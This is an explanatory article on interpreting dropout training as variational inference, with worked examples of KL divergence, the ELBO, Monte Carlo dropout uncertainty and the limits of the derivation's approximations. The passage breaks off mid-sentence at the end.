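# Dropout as variational inference, and why a single Gaussian understates posterior uncertainty

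## What are a posterior, a KL divergence and dropout?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random subset of their units at every training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to keep large networks from memorising small training sets. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets training with dropout as variational inference, a technique from Bayesian statistics that fits a simple probability distribution over the network's weights to the far more complicated one given by Bayes' theorem. If this interpretation is right, any network with dropout also yields an estimate of its own uncertainty, with little extra computation. The estimate's reliability depends on how well the simple distribution fits. The usual textbook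 choice, a single Gaussian (the bell curve), tends to be too narrow.

### One answer, far from the data

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, so the network gives a single answer for every input, even one unlike anything in the training set. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs and receives a photograph of a cat. The same problem occurs in numerical prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in the main text of *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained a network with five hidden layers on part of a record of about 200 carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used it to predict levels well past the end of the training data. In ordinary use, the network returned an implausible value with no indication that it was a guess.

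A classifier does at least output probabilities, which looks like a remedy. For a very common kind of network it isn't one, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units is linear within each of finitely many regions of the input space, and a straight line leading away from the origin eventually stays in one region for good. From there on each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, converts that growing gap into a probability approaching 1. The theorem needs no region to give two classes identical coefficients, which is a very weak condition. Dividing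 all the scores by a constant, a popular fix for overconfidence, only moves the problem further out. (Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover images.)

What would a distribution over weights add? Many weight settings fit the training data about equally well and disagree elsewhere, so averaging their predictions should pull the confidence down where they disagree. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked this out for two classes and a Gaussian over the weights. Under two standard approximations, averaging replaces the network's score $f(x)$ with

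$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the score at the average weights and $v(x)$ is the variance of the score across weight settings. Far from the data both $f(x)$ and the square root of $v(x)$ grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence tends to a limit below 1.

How far the limit falls below 1 depends on the width of the Gaussian, and a narrow enough Gaussian leaves it close to 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledged in their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, that finite networks with a distribution over their weights can still underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

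### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(D|w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the observed outputs. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

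$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D|w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is called the evidence. The predictive distribution for an output $y$ at a new input $x$ averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighting each by its posterior probability: $p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw$. A Bayesian neural network has a prior and a posterior over its weights instead of one fixed weight setting.

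In a toy case used again later, there are only two weight settings, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5. The data have probability 0.18 under A and 0.02 under B, so the evidence is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10, and the posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If a new event has probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B, its predictive probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The evidence is a sum of two terms when there are only two settings, but for a real network it is an integral over all the weights. No formula solves this integral, because the weights act through the network's non-linear units. Approximating it on a grid is also infeasible, since even a tiny network with a thousand weights would need $10^{1000}$ points at ten values per weight. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) studies a posterior with millions of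 dimensions and many modes, or local peaks. Some modes correspond to different functions, while others are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives the same function at a different point in weight space.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread of a predictive distribution combines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right parameter (in a network, the weights $w$), with observation noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a kitchen scale's readings scatter around a bag's true weight with a standard deviation of 2 grams, and we know nothing about the bag beforehand. After $n$ weighings, the posterior variance of the bag's weight is $4/n$, and the variance of the next reading is $4 + 4/n$: 8 after one weighing, 5 after four and 4.04 after a hundred. The $4/n$ term is the epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data,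 while the constant 4 is observation noise, which would remain even if we knew the bag's weight exactly.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. A better scale would reduce the "irreducible" 4, and Gal makes the same point about measurement noise in general. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) go further in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. Within one fixed model the distinction is clear enough, and the epistemic part is the one that an approximation to the posterior can get wrong.

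### What to compare an approximation with

Judging an approximate posterior requires comparing it with something close to the exact one. For a finite network, the usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples by treating the weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over a surface shaped by the posterior, and then accepts or rejects the position where it ends up. HMC needs the posterior only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't have to compute the evidence, and in the long run its samples follow the exact posterior. The method began in physics in 1987, and Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, recounts that his work on neural networks was its first use in statistics.

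The long run takes so much computation that Izmailov and colleagues spread it over 512 specialised chips. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even then, the chains (independent runs of the sampler) had not fully converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed those samples and found that the accuracy of separate chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. HMC is the best reference available for networks of that size, but it is still an approximation.

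The other reference is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression with Gaussian noise, its posterior has an exact formula, but the time needed to compute it grows with the cube of the number of data points. Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width goes to infinity, so on small regression problems we can compute the infinite network's posterior exactly. Gal and Ghahramani caution that the infinite network's properties do not transfer easily to finite networks.

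### The KL divergence, in both directions

Variational inference approximates the posterior instead of sampling from it. It searches a manageable set of distributions, called the approximating family, for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. In *Variational Inference*, Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) describe this as turning inference into optimisation. It tends to be faster than sampling, but it lacks sampling's guarantee of eventually reaching the exact answer.

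"Closest" needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw,$$

the average under $q$ of log $q$ minus log $p$, with the posterior in the role of $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Averaging under the posterior instead gives the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and the two generally disagree.

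Take the posterior from the toy case, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and let $q$ give 0.5 to each. With natural logarithms:

- $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$
- $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$

Now suppose $q$ puts all its probability on A. The first divergence falls to $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.11, while the forward KL becomes infinite, because the posterior gives some probability to B and $q$ gives it none. Variational inference uses the first divergence, so it favors the $q$ that ignores B, which is the source of the problem with narrow fits. The first divergence can also be infinite, when $q$ gives probability to something the posterior excludes. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that the KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, so it is a "distance" only in a loose sense.

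### Minimising a divergence from something unknown

There is an obvious snag: the divergence contains the posterior, and the posterior is what nobody can compute. Three lines of algebra get round it. Write $\mathbb{E}_q$ for an average under $q$, and replace the posterior using Bayes' theorem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w|D)) &= \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w|D)] \\
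&= \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w)] + \log p(D) \\
&= \log p(D) - \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))\big\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Rearranged, the last line reads

$$\log p(D) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w|D)).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. Its first term is larger when $q$ favours weights that explain the data, and its second term lowers the ELBO as $q$ moves away from the prior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

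The identity holds in the toy example. The log evidence is $\ln 0.10 = -2.30$. For the even split, $q$ equals the prior, so the penalty is zero and the ELBO is $0.5\ln 0.18 + 0.5\ln 0.02 = -2.81$. The difference is 0.51, which is the divergence found above. In a real network the log evidence is unknown, so we can watch the ELBO rise during training without knowing how much divergence is left.

### Dropout as its inventors used it

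Hinton and colleagues originally proposed dropout to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training set but poorly on new data. They attributed overfitting to co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only when several other specific units are present. Dropout randomly omits units during training, so a unit can't depend on particular others being there. Their argument did not involve posteriors or KL divergences.

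Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, set out the procedure in full. Let $y$ be the vector of outputs from one layer, and let $p$, standing alone, be the keep probability, the chance that a unit is not dropped. For each training example:

1. Draw an independent random number $r_j$ for every unit $j$, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Multiply each output by its number, $\tilde{y}_j = r_j y_j$, and feed $W\tilde{y} + b$ to the next layer, where $W$ holds the layer's weights and $b$ its offsets.
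3. Compute the error, and send the gradients back through the surviving units only.

Dropout makes a new random choice of which units to keep for each training example. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ "thinned" networks, which all share one set of weights, and training samples only a tiny fraction of them. The probability $p$ of keeping a unit is typically 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs.

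At test time, every unit is usually kept and the weights are multiplied by $p$. Take a unit with output 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and $p = 0.5$. During training it contributes 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 3. At test time the weight is halved, so the unit always contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. (Dividing by $p$ during training and leaving the weights unchanged afterwards is equivalent.) This scaling matches the average input to the next layer, but generally not the average output of the whole network, because the units in between are non-linear. For a network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, Hinton and colleagues found that the scaling gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the predictions of all the thinned networks.

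Dropout reduced overfitting in tests by Srivastava and colleagues. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights had a test error of 1.62%, and adding dropout to the same architecture lowered it to 1.25%. Dropout brought no gain with only 100 or 500 training examples, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. For linear regression, they showed that dropping inputs is equivalent, averaged over the random draws, to adding a penalty on squared weights. The penalty's strength is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, and it is heavier for inputs that vary more. No such formula is known for deep networks.

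They also tried multiplying each unit's output by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$, the same mean and variance as the 0-or-1 noise when it is rescaled to mean 1. This Gaussian dropout did about as well, with 0.95% error on MNIST against 1.08% for the original Bernoulli dropout.

Both papers mention Bayesian averaging as the computationally demanding method that dropout stands in for. Dropout weights all its thinned networks equally, whereas a Bayesian average weights each model by its posterior probability, which Srivastava and colleagues call "the more correct approach". They compared the methods on a small genetics dataset, scoring predictions in bits, where higher is better. A Bayesian neural network scored 623, a dropout network 567 and a standard network 440. In another experiment, they left dropout on at test time and averaged the predictions of randomly thinned networks.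 About 50 samples were enough to match the weight-scaling shortcut, and since more samples helped only slightly, they recommended the shortcut. They did not use the spread of those predictions, which Gal and Ghahramani later interpreted as uncertainty.

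## How does training with dropout minimise a KL divergence?

Variational inference for neural networks is almost twenty years older than dropout. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp gave every weight its own Gaussian and trained the network with a penalty on the information in its weights. They argued from data compression, but Gal points out that their objective is identical to the ELBO. They could calculate it only for networks with one hidden layer. In 2011 Graves made the method practical for large networks by estimating the likelihood term from random draws and small batches of data. Its results were still poor, which Gal suggests may be because it treated the weights as independent. Gaussians also double the number of parameters, since each weight needs a mean and a width.

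Gal and Ghahramani kept the ELBO and the random draws but chose a different approximating family. With that family and a few approximations, maximising the ELBO is ordinary dropout training.

### From random units to random weights

Dropout puts its randomness in the units, whereas a Bayesian neural network has random weights. For a network with one hidden layer, a line of algebra converts one into the other. Let $x$ be a row of $Q$ inputs, $M_1$ the $Q \times K$ matrix of weights leading to $K$ hidden units, $b$ the hidden units' offsets, $\phi$ their non-linearity, and $M_2$ the $K \times D$ matrix leading to $D$ outputs. Dropout draws one vector of zeros and ones for the inputs and another for the hidden units. If we write those vectors along the diagonals of two matrices, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the output is

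$$\hat{y} = \phi(x Z_1 M_1 + b)\, Z_2 M_2 .$$

Here $xZ_1$ is the input with some entries dropped, but we can also group the terms as $Z_1M_1$, which is a weight matrix with some rows set to zero. The same goes for $Z_2M_2$, because row $k$ of $M_2$ holds all the outgoing weights of hidden unit $k$. Suppose two hidden units output 2 and 5 and have outgoing weights 3 and −1. Dropping the unit that outputs 2 gives 0 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = −5. Setting its weight to zero instead gives 2 × 0 + 5 × (−1), which is also −5.

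Each pass of dropout training therefore runs a network with random weights, and the distribution of those weights can serve as $q$. The matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, which training adjusts, are then parameters of $q$ rather than the weights themselves, just as a mean is a parameter of a Gaussian.

Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. For regression, dropout training then minimises

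$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 + \lambda_1\|M_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|M_2\|^2 + \lambda_3\|b\|^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_n$ is the correct output for example $n$, $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's output under a fresh random choice of units, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty. The double bars denote a sum of squared entries. The derivation has to recover this formula from the ELBO.

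### Two narrow peaks for each row

Under dropout, a row of weights has only two possible values: its learned vector or zero. Such a distribution has no density, and the formula for the KL divergence needs one. Gal and Ghahramani therefore blur each value slightly. For a row $w$ with learned vector $m$, they set

$$q(w) = p\,\mathcal{N}(m,\, s^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(0,\, s^2 I),$$

a mixture of two Gaussians with the same small width $s$. The peak at $m$ carries weight $p$, the keep probability, and the peak at zero carries the rest. To draw from this distribution, toss a coin $z$ that comes up 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then add a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

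$$w = z\,m + s\,\epsilon .$$

Under $q$, the rows are independent of each other, but the weights within a row are not, because dropout sets them all to zero together. Two weights in the same row with learned values $a$ and $c$ have covariance $p(1-p)ac$. For $a = 2$, $c = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the covariance is 1.5, whereas Hinton and van Camp's separate Gaussians would give zero. Gal chose to factorise $q$ by rows for this reason.

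The offsets, which dropout never removes, each get a single narrow Gaussian. The prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/l$, where $l$ is a constant called the length-scale. Gal and Ghahramani set $p$ and $s$ by hand, so $q$ has no more learned parameters than an ordinary network.

### One random draw per data point

To write out the ELBO for regression, suppose the observed outputs scatter around the network's output with Gaussian noise of variance $1/\tau$. The number $\tau$ is the noise precision: a large $\tau$ means little noise. The log-likelihood of one example is then $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2$ plus a constant, and

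$$\mathrm{ELBO} = -\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_q\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) + \text{constant}.$$

The squared error is still inside an average over $q$. Calculating that average exactly would mean running the network with every combination of kept and dropped units. With 10 inputs and 50 hidden units, there are $2^{60}$ combinations, or about $10^{18}$.

So Gal and Ghahramani estimate this term by drawing one set of weights from $q$ for each training example and using the squared error from that single pass. This estimate is very noisy but unbiased, because its average over draws equals the exact term. Training then alternates between drawing new weights and taking one gradient step. With suitable step sizes, this converges to the same optima as ascent on the exact ELBO. The distributions of the coins $z$ and the noise $\epsilon$ do not depend on $m$,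 so the gradient passes through $w = zm + s\epsilon$ to the learned vector $m$. When each step uses only a batch of examples, multiplying the batch's error by $N$ over the batch size keeps the estimate unbiased. Apart from the tiny noise $\epsilon$, each pass is a dropout pass.

Dropout draws a separate mask for each example. This is compatible with assuming one unknown set of weights behind all the data, because the log-likelihood is a sum over examples and each term can be estimated separately. Gal and Ghahramani's poster on the same result, *Modern Deep Learning through Bayesian Eyes*, uses one draw for the whole dataset instead, and both estimates have the right average.

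Averaging the squared error over $q$ penalises spread in the predictions as well as inaccuracy. Suppose a hidden unit has output 2, outgoing weight 2 and $p = 0.5$, and the correct answer is 3. The prediction is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the squared error is 1 or 9 and averages 5. The average prediction is 2, which has a squared error of 1, and the other 4 is the variance of the prediction. The likelihood term penalises this variance only at the training inputs. Predictions elsewhere can vary between passes without penalty, which gives some reason to hope that their variation will track epistemic uncertainty.

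### Where weight decay comes from

What remains is the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. For one row of $d$ weights, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \text{prior}(w)],$$

where $H(q) = -\int q \log q$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is.

The term involving the prior can be computed exactly. The log of a Gaussian prior is $-\tfrac{l^2}{2}\|w\|^2$ plus a constant. Without the noise, the row has squared length $\|m\|^2$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, and the noise adds $d s^2$ on average. The average of $\tfrac{l^2}{2}\|w\|^2$ is therefore $\tfrac{l^2}{2}(p\|m\|^2 + d s^2)$.

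The entropy has no such formula, because it contains the logarithm of a sum of two Gaussians. Here comes the approximation. If the peaks lie many widths apart, then near either peak the other contributes almost nothing. The entropy is then that of one narrow Gaussian plus that of the coin toss, $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Moving the peaks further apart changes neither quantity, so $m$ drops out of the entropy altogether. Putting the parts together,

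$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) \approx \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\left(l^2s^2 - \ln s^2 - 1 - \ln l^2\right) - H(p).$$

In the KL term, only $\tfrac{p l^2}{2}\|m\|^2$ depends on the learned vector $m$. Summing it over rows penalises the squared entries of the whole matrix, which is weight decay. A row with learned weights 0.6 and −0.8 has squared length 1, so with $p = 0.9$ and $l = 1$ it adds 0.45 to the KL term.

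Because the weight decay is proportional to $p$, a layer that keeps half its inputs should have five-eighths of the decay of a layer that keeps 80% of them, if both have the same prior. Using the same decay for both layers implicitly gives them different priors.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the assumption that the peaks are far apart by supposing that the network has many hidden units and that the entries of the means are normally distributed. The distance between the peaks then grows with the number of entries in a row. For example, suppose each entry and the width of a peak are both 0.1. With one entry, the peaks are a single width apart and overlap heavily, but with 100 entries they are $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$ apart, or ten widths.

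Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, objected that neither supposition is sure to hold. Training changes the learned vectors, so their entries may not stay normally distributed. Modern networks also start with their weights scaled so that a vector's length stays roughly constant however many entries it has. The objection is right but matters little. Hron and colleagues reached the same training objective without either supposition. Also, however much the peaks overlap, the coin toss adds between zero and $H(p)$ to the entropy of the row, so the error in the KL term is at most $H(p)$ per row, or 0.33 when $p = 0.9$. With a very small $s$, the peaks overlap only if the learned vector is almost exactly zero, even in a network with few hidden units.

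### Shrinking the peaks

A draw from $q$ is $zm$ plus a little noise, while dropout uses $zm$ exactly. Letting $s$ go to zero would remove the noise, but the KL term contains $-\tfrac{d}{2}\ln s^2$, which goes to infinity as $s$ shrinks.

Gal and Ghahramani fix $s$ slightly above zero, near machine precision, the smallest relative difference that a computer's number format can represent. Their example is $10^{-33}$, for which $\ln s$ is about −76. Noise that small disappears in rounding, so in practice the sampled weights are $zm$. The KL term stays finite, and the part containing $s$ has no effect on the gradients because it does not depend on $m$.

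It does have an effect on the value of the ELBO. Each weight contributes about 76 to the KL term, so a network with a thousand weights has an ELBO some 76,000 below what it would otherwise be. The divergence from the posterior is larger by the same amount. At $10^{-16}$, close to the precision of ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the contribution would be about 37 per weight. An absolute divergence that depends on the number format isn't informative, and only differences between settings of $M_1$, $M_2$ and $b$ mean anything here. (Whether any proper divergence survives at zero width is a separate question.)

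The width $s$ must also be fixed during training. The KL term alone is smallest when $s$ equals the prior's standard deviation, $1/l$, so it would favour wider peaks if the optimiser could adjust $s$. Dropout minimises the divergence over the learned matrices and offsets only, with the width and the keep probability held fixed.

Now collect the pieces. Take the negative of the estimated ELBO, drop the constants, and divide by $\tau N$. Allowing each weight matrix its own $p_i$ and $l_i$, and writing $l_b$ for the length-scale of the offsets, this leaves

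$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 + \frac{p_1 l_1^2}{2N\tau}\|M_1\|^2 + \frac{p_2 l_2^2}{2N\tau}\|M_2\|^2 + \frac{l_b^2}{2N\tau}\|b\|^2 .$$

This is the dropout objective, with $\lambda_i = p_i l_i^2/(2N\tau)$ for the weight matrices and the same expression without $p_i$ for the offsets. Gal compares the two training procedures in his thesis. They run the same loop, and their gradients differ only by the constant factor $1/(N\tau)$ if the KL term's gradient matches the weight decay's. He calls this requirement the KL condition.

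### What the weight decay implies about the noise

Turning that relation round gives

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda},$$

where $\tau$ is the noise precision, $p$ the keep probability, $l$ the prior length-scale, $N$ the number of training examples and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Someone who has trained a dropout network already knows $p$, $N$ and $\lambda$, so choosing $l$ fixes the observation noise that the network implicitly assumes.

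With $N = 1000$, $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the denominator is 0.2. This gives $\tau = 4.5$ and a noise variance of $1/4.5 = 0.22$.

The name "length-scale" comes from the first layer. Dividing the inputs by $l$ has the same effect as dividing the first layer's weights by $l$, so $l$ has the units of the inputs. A short length-scale allows large weights and functions that vary quickly, while a long one favours smooth functions. Gal suggests choosing $l$ from the spacing of the data and a prior belief about how quickly the function varies, or tuning it on held-out data. For the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, Gal and Ghahramani used a weight decay of $10^{-6}$, which they equated with a precision of $10^5$. That is a noise standard deviation of about 0.003 on the normalised scale.

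The identity is easy to misapply:

- Gal's thesis and most software define $p$ as the chance of dropping a unit. Putting 0.1 in place of 0.9 in the example gives $\tau = 0.5$ and a noise variance of 2, nine times too large.
- The 2 in the denominator belongs to a loss with $1/(2N)$ in front. With the mean squared error, which has $1/N$, the 2 disappears and the example gives $\tau = 9$.
- A fixed $\lambda$ does not mean a fixed noise level. With ten times as much data and the same $\lambda$, the implied noise variance rises from 0.22 to 2.2. Keeping it constant requires a $\lambda$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

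In classification, the noise comes from the class probabilities and $\tau$ is 1. The same relation then determines the length-scale through $l^2 = 2N\lambda/p$, which gives $l = 0.47$ for the numbers above.

### Mean and variance from repeated passes

For predictions, Gal and Ghahramani average over $q$ in place of the posterior, and they approximate the average by sampling, which means leaving dropout on. Run the network $T$ times on the same input $x$, with new random masks each time, and call the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$. For a single output, the predictive mean and variance are

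$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2 .$$

This is called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. The variance formula follows from the law of total variance, which says that the total variance is the average variance within each pass plus the variance between the passes' means. The variance within every pass is the noise variance, $1/\tau$. The variance between passes reflects disagreement among the sampled weights and is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

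Suppose the network from the example above gives 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 in five passes. Their mean is 5.5/5 = 1.1. Their squares sum to 6.25 and average 1.25, so the variance between passes is 1.25 − 1.1² = 0.04. Adding the noise variance of 0.22 gives a total variance of 0.26, or a standard deviation of about 0.51.

Five passes are too few for serious use. The variance formula measures spread around the sample's own mean, so with $T$ passes it returns on average only $(T-1)/T$ of the true spread, a shortfall of a fifth with five passes and 1% with a hundred. Gal's description of the formula as unbiased therefore isn't quite right. The passes don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

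A more serious weakness is that about 85% of the total variance here comes from the noise variance $1/\tau$, which depends on a setting chosen by hand. The training objective contains $l$ and $\tau$ only through $\lambda$, so changing $l$ while holding $\lambda$ fixed does not change the trained network or its five outputs. It does change the noise variance. With $l = 2$, the noise variance is 0.056 and the total falls to 0.10. With $l = 0.5$, the total is 0.93. The same network can therefore give a standard deviation of 0.31 or 0.96, and we need further evidence, such as errors on held-out data, to determine which is closer to the truth.

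For classification, MC dropout averages the class probabilities from the passes, and there is no $1/\tau$ to add. Gal uses a network that separates dogs from cats to show why the average alone is not enough. If every pass gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if half the passes give 0 and half give 1. In both cases, the entropy of the averaged prediction is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. To tell the cases apart, Gal subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes from this value. The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It is 0 when every pass gives 0.5, because the sampled networks all make the same prediction, that the picture is ambiguous. It is 0.69 when confident passes contradict each other, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

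Under the regression model, the predictive distribution is an average of many Gaussians, one for each setting of the weights, and it can have several peaks. Gal and Ghahramani expect it to have many, and note that its mean and variance describe it only partly.

### As a Gaussian process, or as a Bayesian neural network

The derivation so far starts from a network with a prior on its weights. Gal and Ghahramani originally started from a Gaussian process and arrived at the network.

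A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, a rule for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. They chose

$$C(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\phi(w\cdot x + b)\,\phi(w\cdot x' + b)\,dw\,db .$$

The covariance between two inputs is the product of a random hidden unit's outputs at those inputs, averaged over all possible units. This average is then approximated by one over $K$ randomly drawn units. A Gaussian process with the resulting covariance is equivalent to a network that sums the outputs of $K$ random hidden units using Gaussian weights of variance $1/K$. The input weights are now parameters of the covariance function, and the output weights come from rewriting the process as a sum. The rest of the argument is as before, with the two-peaked $q$ approximating the posterior over both sets of weights.

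A prior variance of $1/K$ corresponds to a squared length-scale of $K$, so the decay on the output weights should be $K$ times as strong as under a prior of variance 1. For a layer of 1,024 units, it should be 1,024 times as strong. A network trained with the same $\lambda$ for all weights would not have this difference.

For more layers, the derivation uses a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. Each process becomes a layer of hidden units. After the first layer, the derivation uses a slightly different covariance function and approximates its integral with a single random draw of the offsets.

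The alternative is to skip the Gaussian process and put a prior on the network's weights directly. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) did this to handle convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which need not correspond to any Gaussian process. A convolution applies one small set of weights to every patch of an image. They rewrote this operation as a matrix product over the patches, so that dropout after a convolution also amounts to sampling weights from $q$. They also found that the usual test-time shortcut of scaling the weights performs poorly with dropout after convolutions, and that averaging random passes fixes this.

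For an ordinary network, the algebra and the posterior are the same whether the model is read as a deep Gaussian process or as a Bayesian neural network, provided the priors match. Gal and Ghahramani say that the deep Gaussian process is "marginalised over its finite rank covariance function parameters". "Finite rank" means that the process has $K$ hidden units per layer rather than infinitely many, which makes it a Bayesian neural network. The Gaussian process reading helps with intuition because it links the choice of non-linearity to the shape of the uncertainty. But the derivation does not bound the gap between the finite network's posterior and that of the infinite process.

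### What "mathematically equivalent" covers

Gal and Ghahramani's main claim is that any network that applies dropout before each layer of weights is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation to" a deep Gaussian process. The equivalence is between two optimisation problems. Up to the approximations in the KL term, the matrices that minimise the dropout loss also bring $q$ closest to the posterior, among all distributions with this two-peaked shape and these fixed values of $p$ and $s$. In practice, gradient descent finds a local optimum of both.

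Minimising the KL divergence finds the family's closest member to the posterior, but that member can still be a poor approximation if the family is poor. The fixed keep probability in particular limits how $q$ can respond to data. Minimising the divergence also doesn't guarantee calibrated uncertainty, where events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, and Gal and Ghahramani state that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the chosen covariance function, and the dropout network inherits that dependence through its non-linearity and prior. They suggest comparing a prediction's uncertainty with that of other predictions from the same model. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most points have between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have between 10 and 15.

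They also stress that they make no simplifying assumptions about dropout as people actually use it. This is true of the random masks, which are the usual ones, but the result also requires weight decay and dropout before every layer of weights. Without weight decay, $\lambda = 0$ and the formula for $\tau$ divides by zero. A finite noise level would then require $l = 0$, which is a flat prior that no probability distribution can match. Convolutional networks at the time typically had dropout only near the output. A layer without dropout uses the same weights on every pass, so repeated passes cannot reveal any uncertainty about them.

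## Is dropout's approximate posterior a Gaussian, and is its divergence defined?

The $q$ in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation has two narrow peaks for each row of weights, but descriptions of MC dropout often call it a Gaussian. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods in engineering, says that MC dropout uses "a Gaussian or Bernoulli variational distribution". These two approximating families come from separate analyses, and each has a different problem with the KL divergence. *Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) more exactly describes $q$ as a mixture of normal distributions, whose divergence from the prior is roughly a quadratic penalty.

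### From two peaks to two points

The confusion is understandable, because Gaussians turn up all over the derivation. The prior, the offsets and the individual peaks are all Gaussian. But as the tiny width $s$ goes to zero, each peak becomes a point mass, a single value with positive probability of its own. For one weight with learned value $m$ and keep probability $p$,

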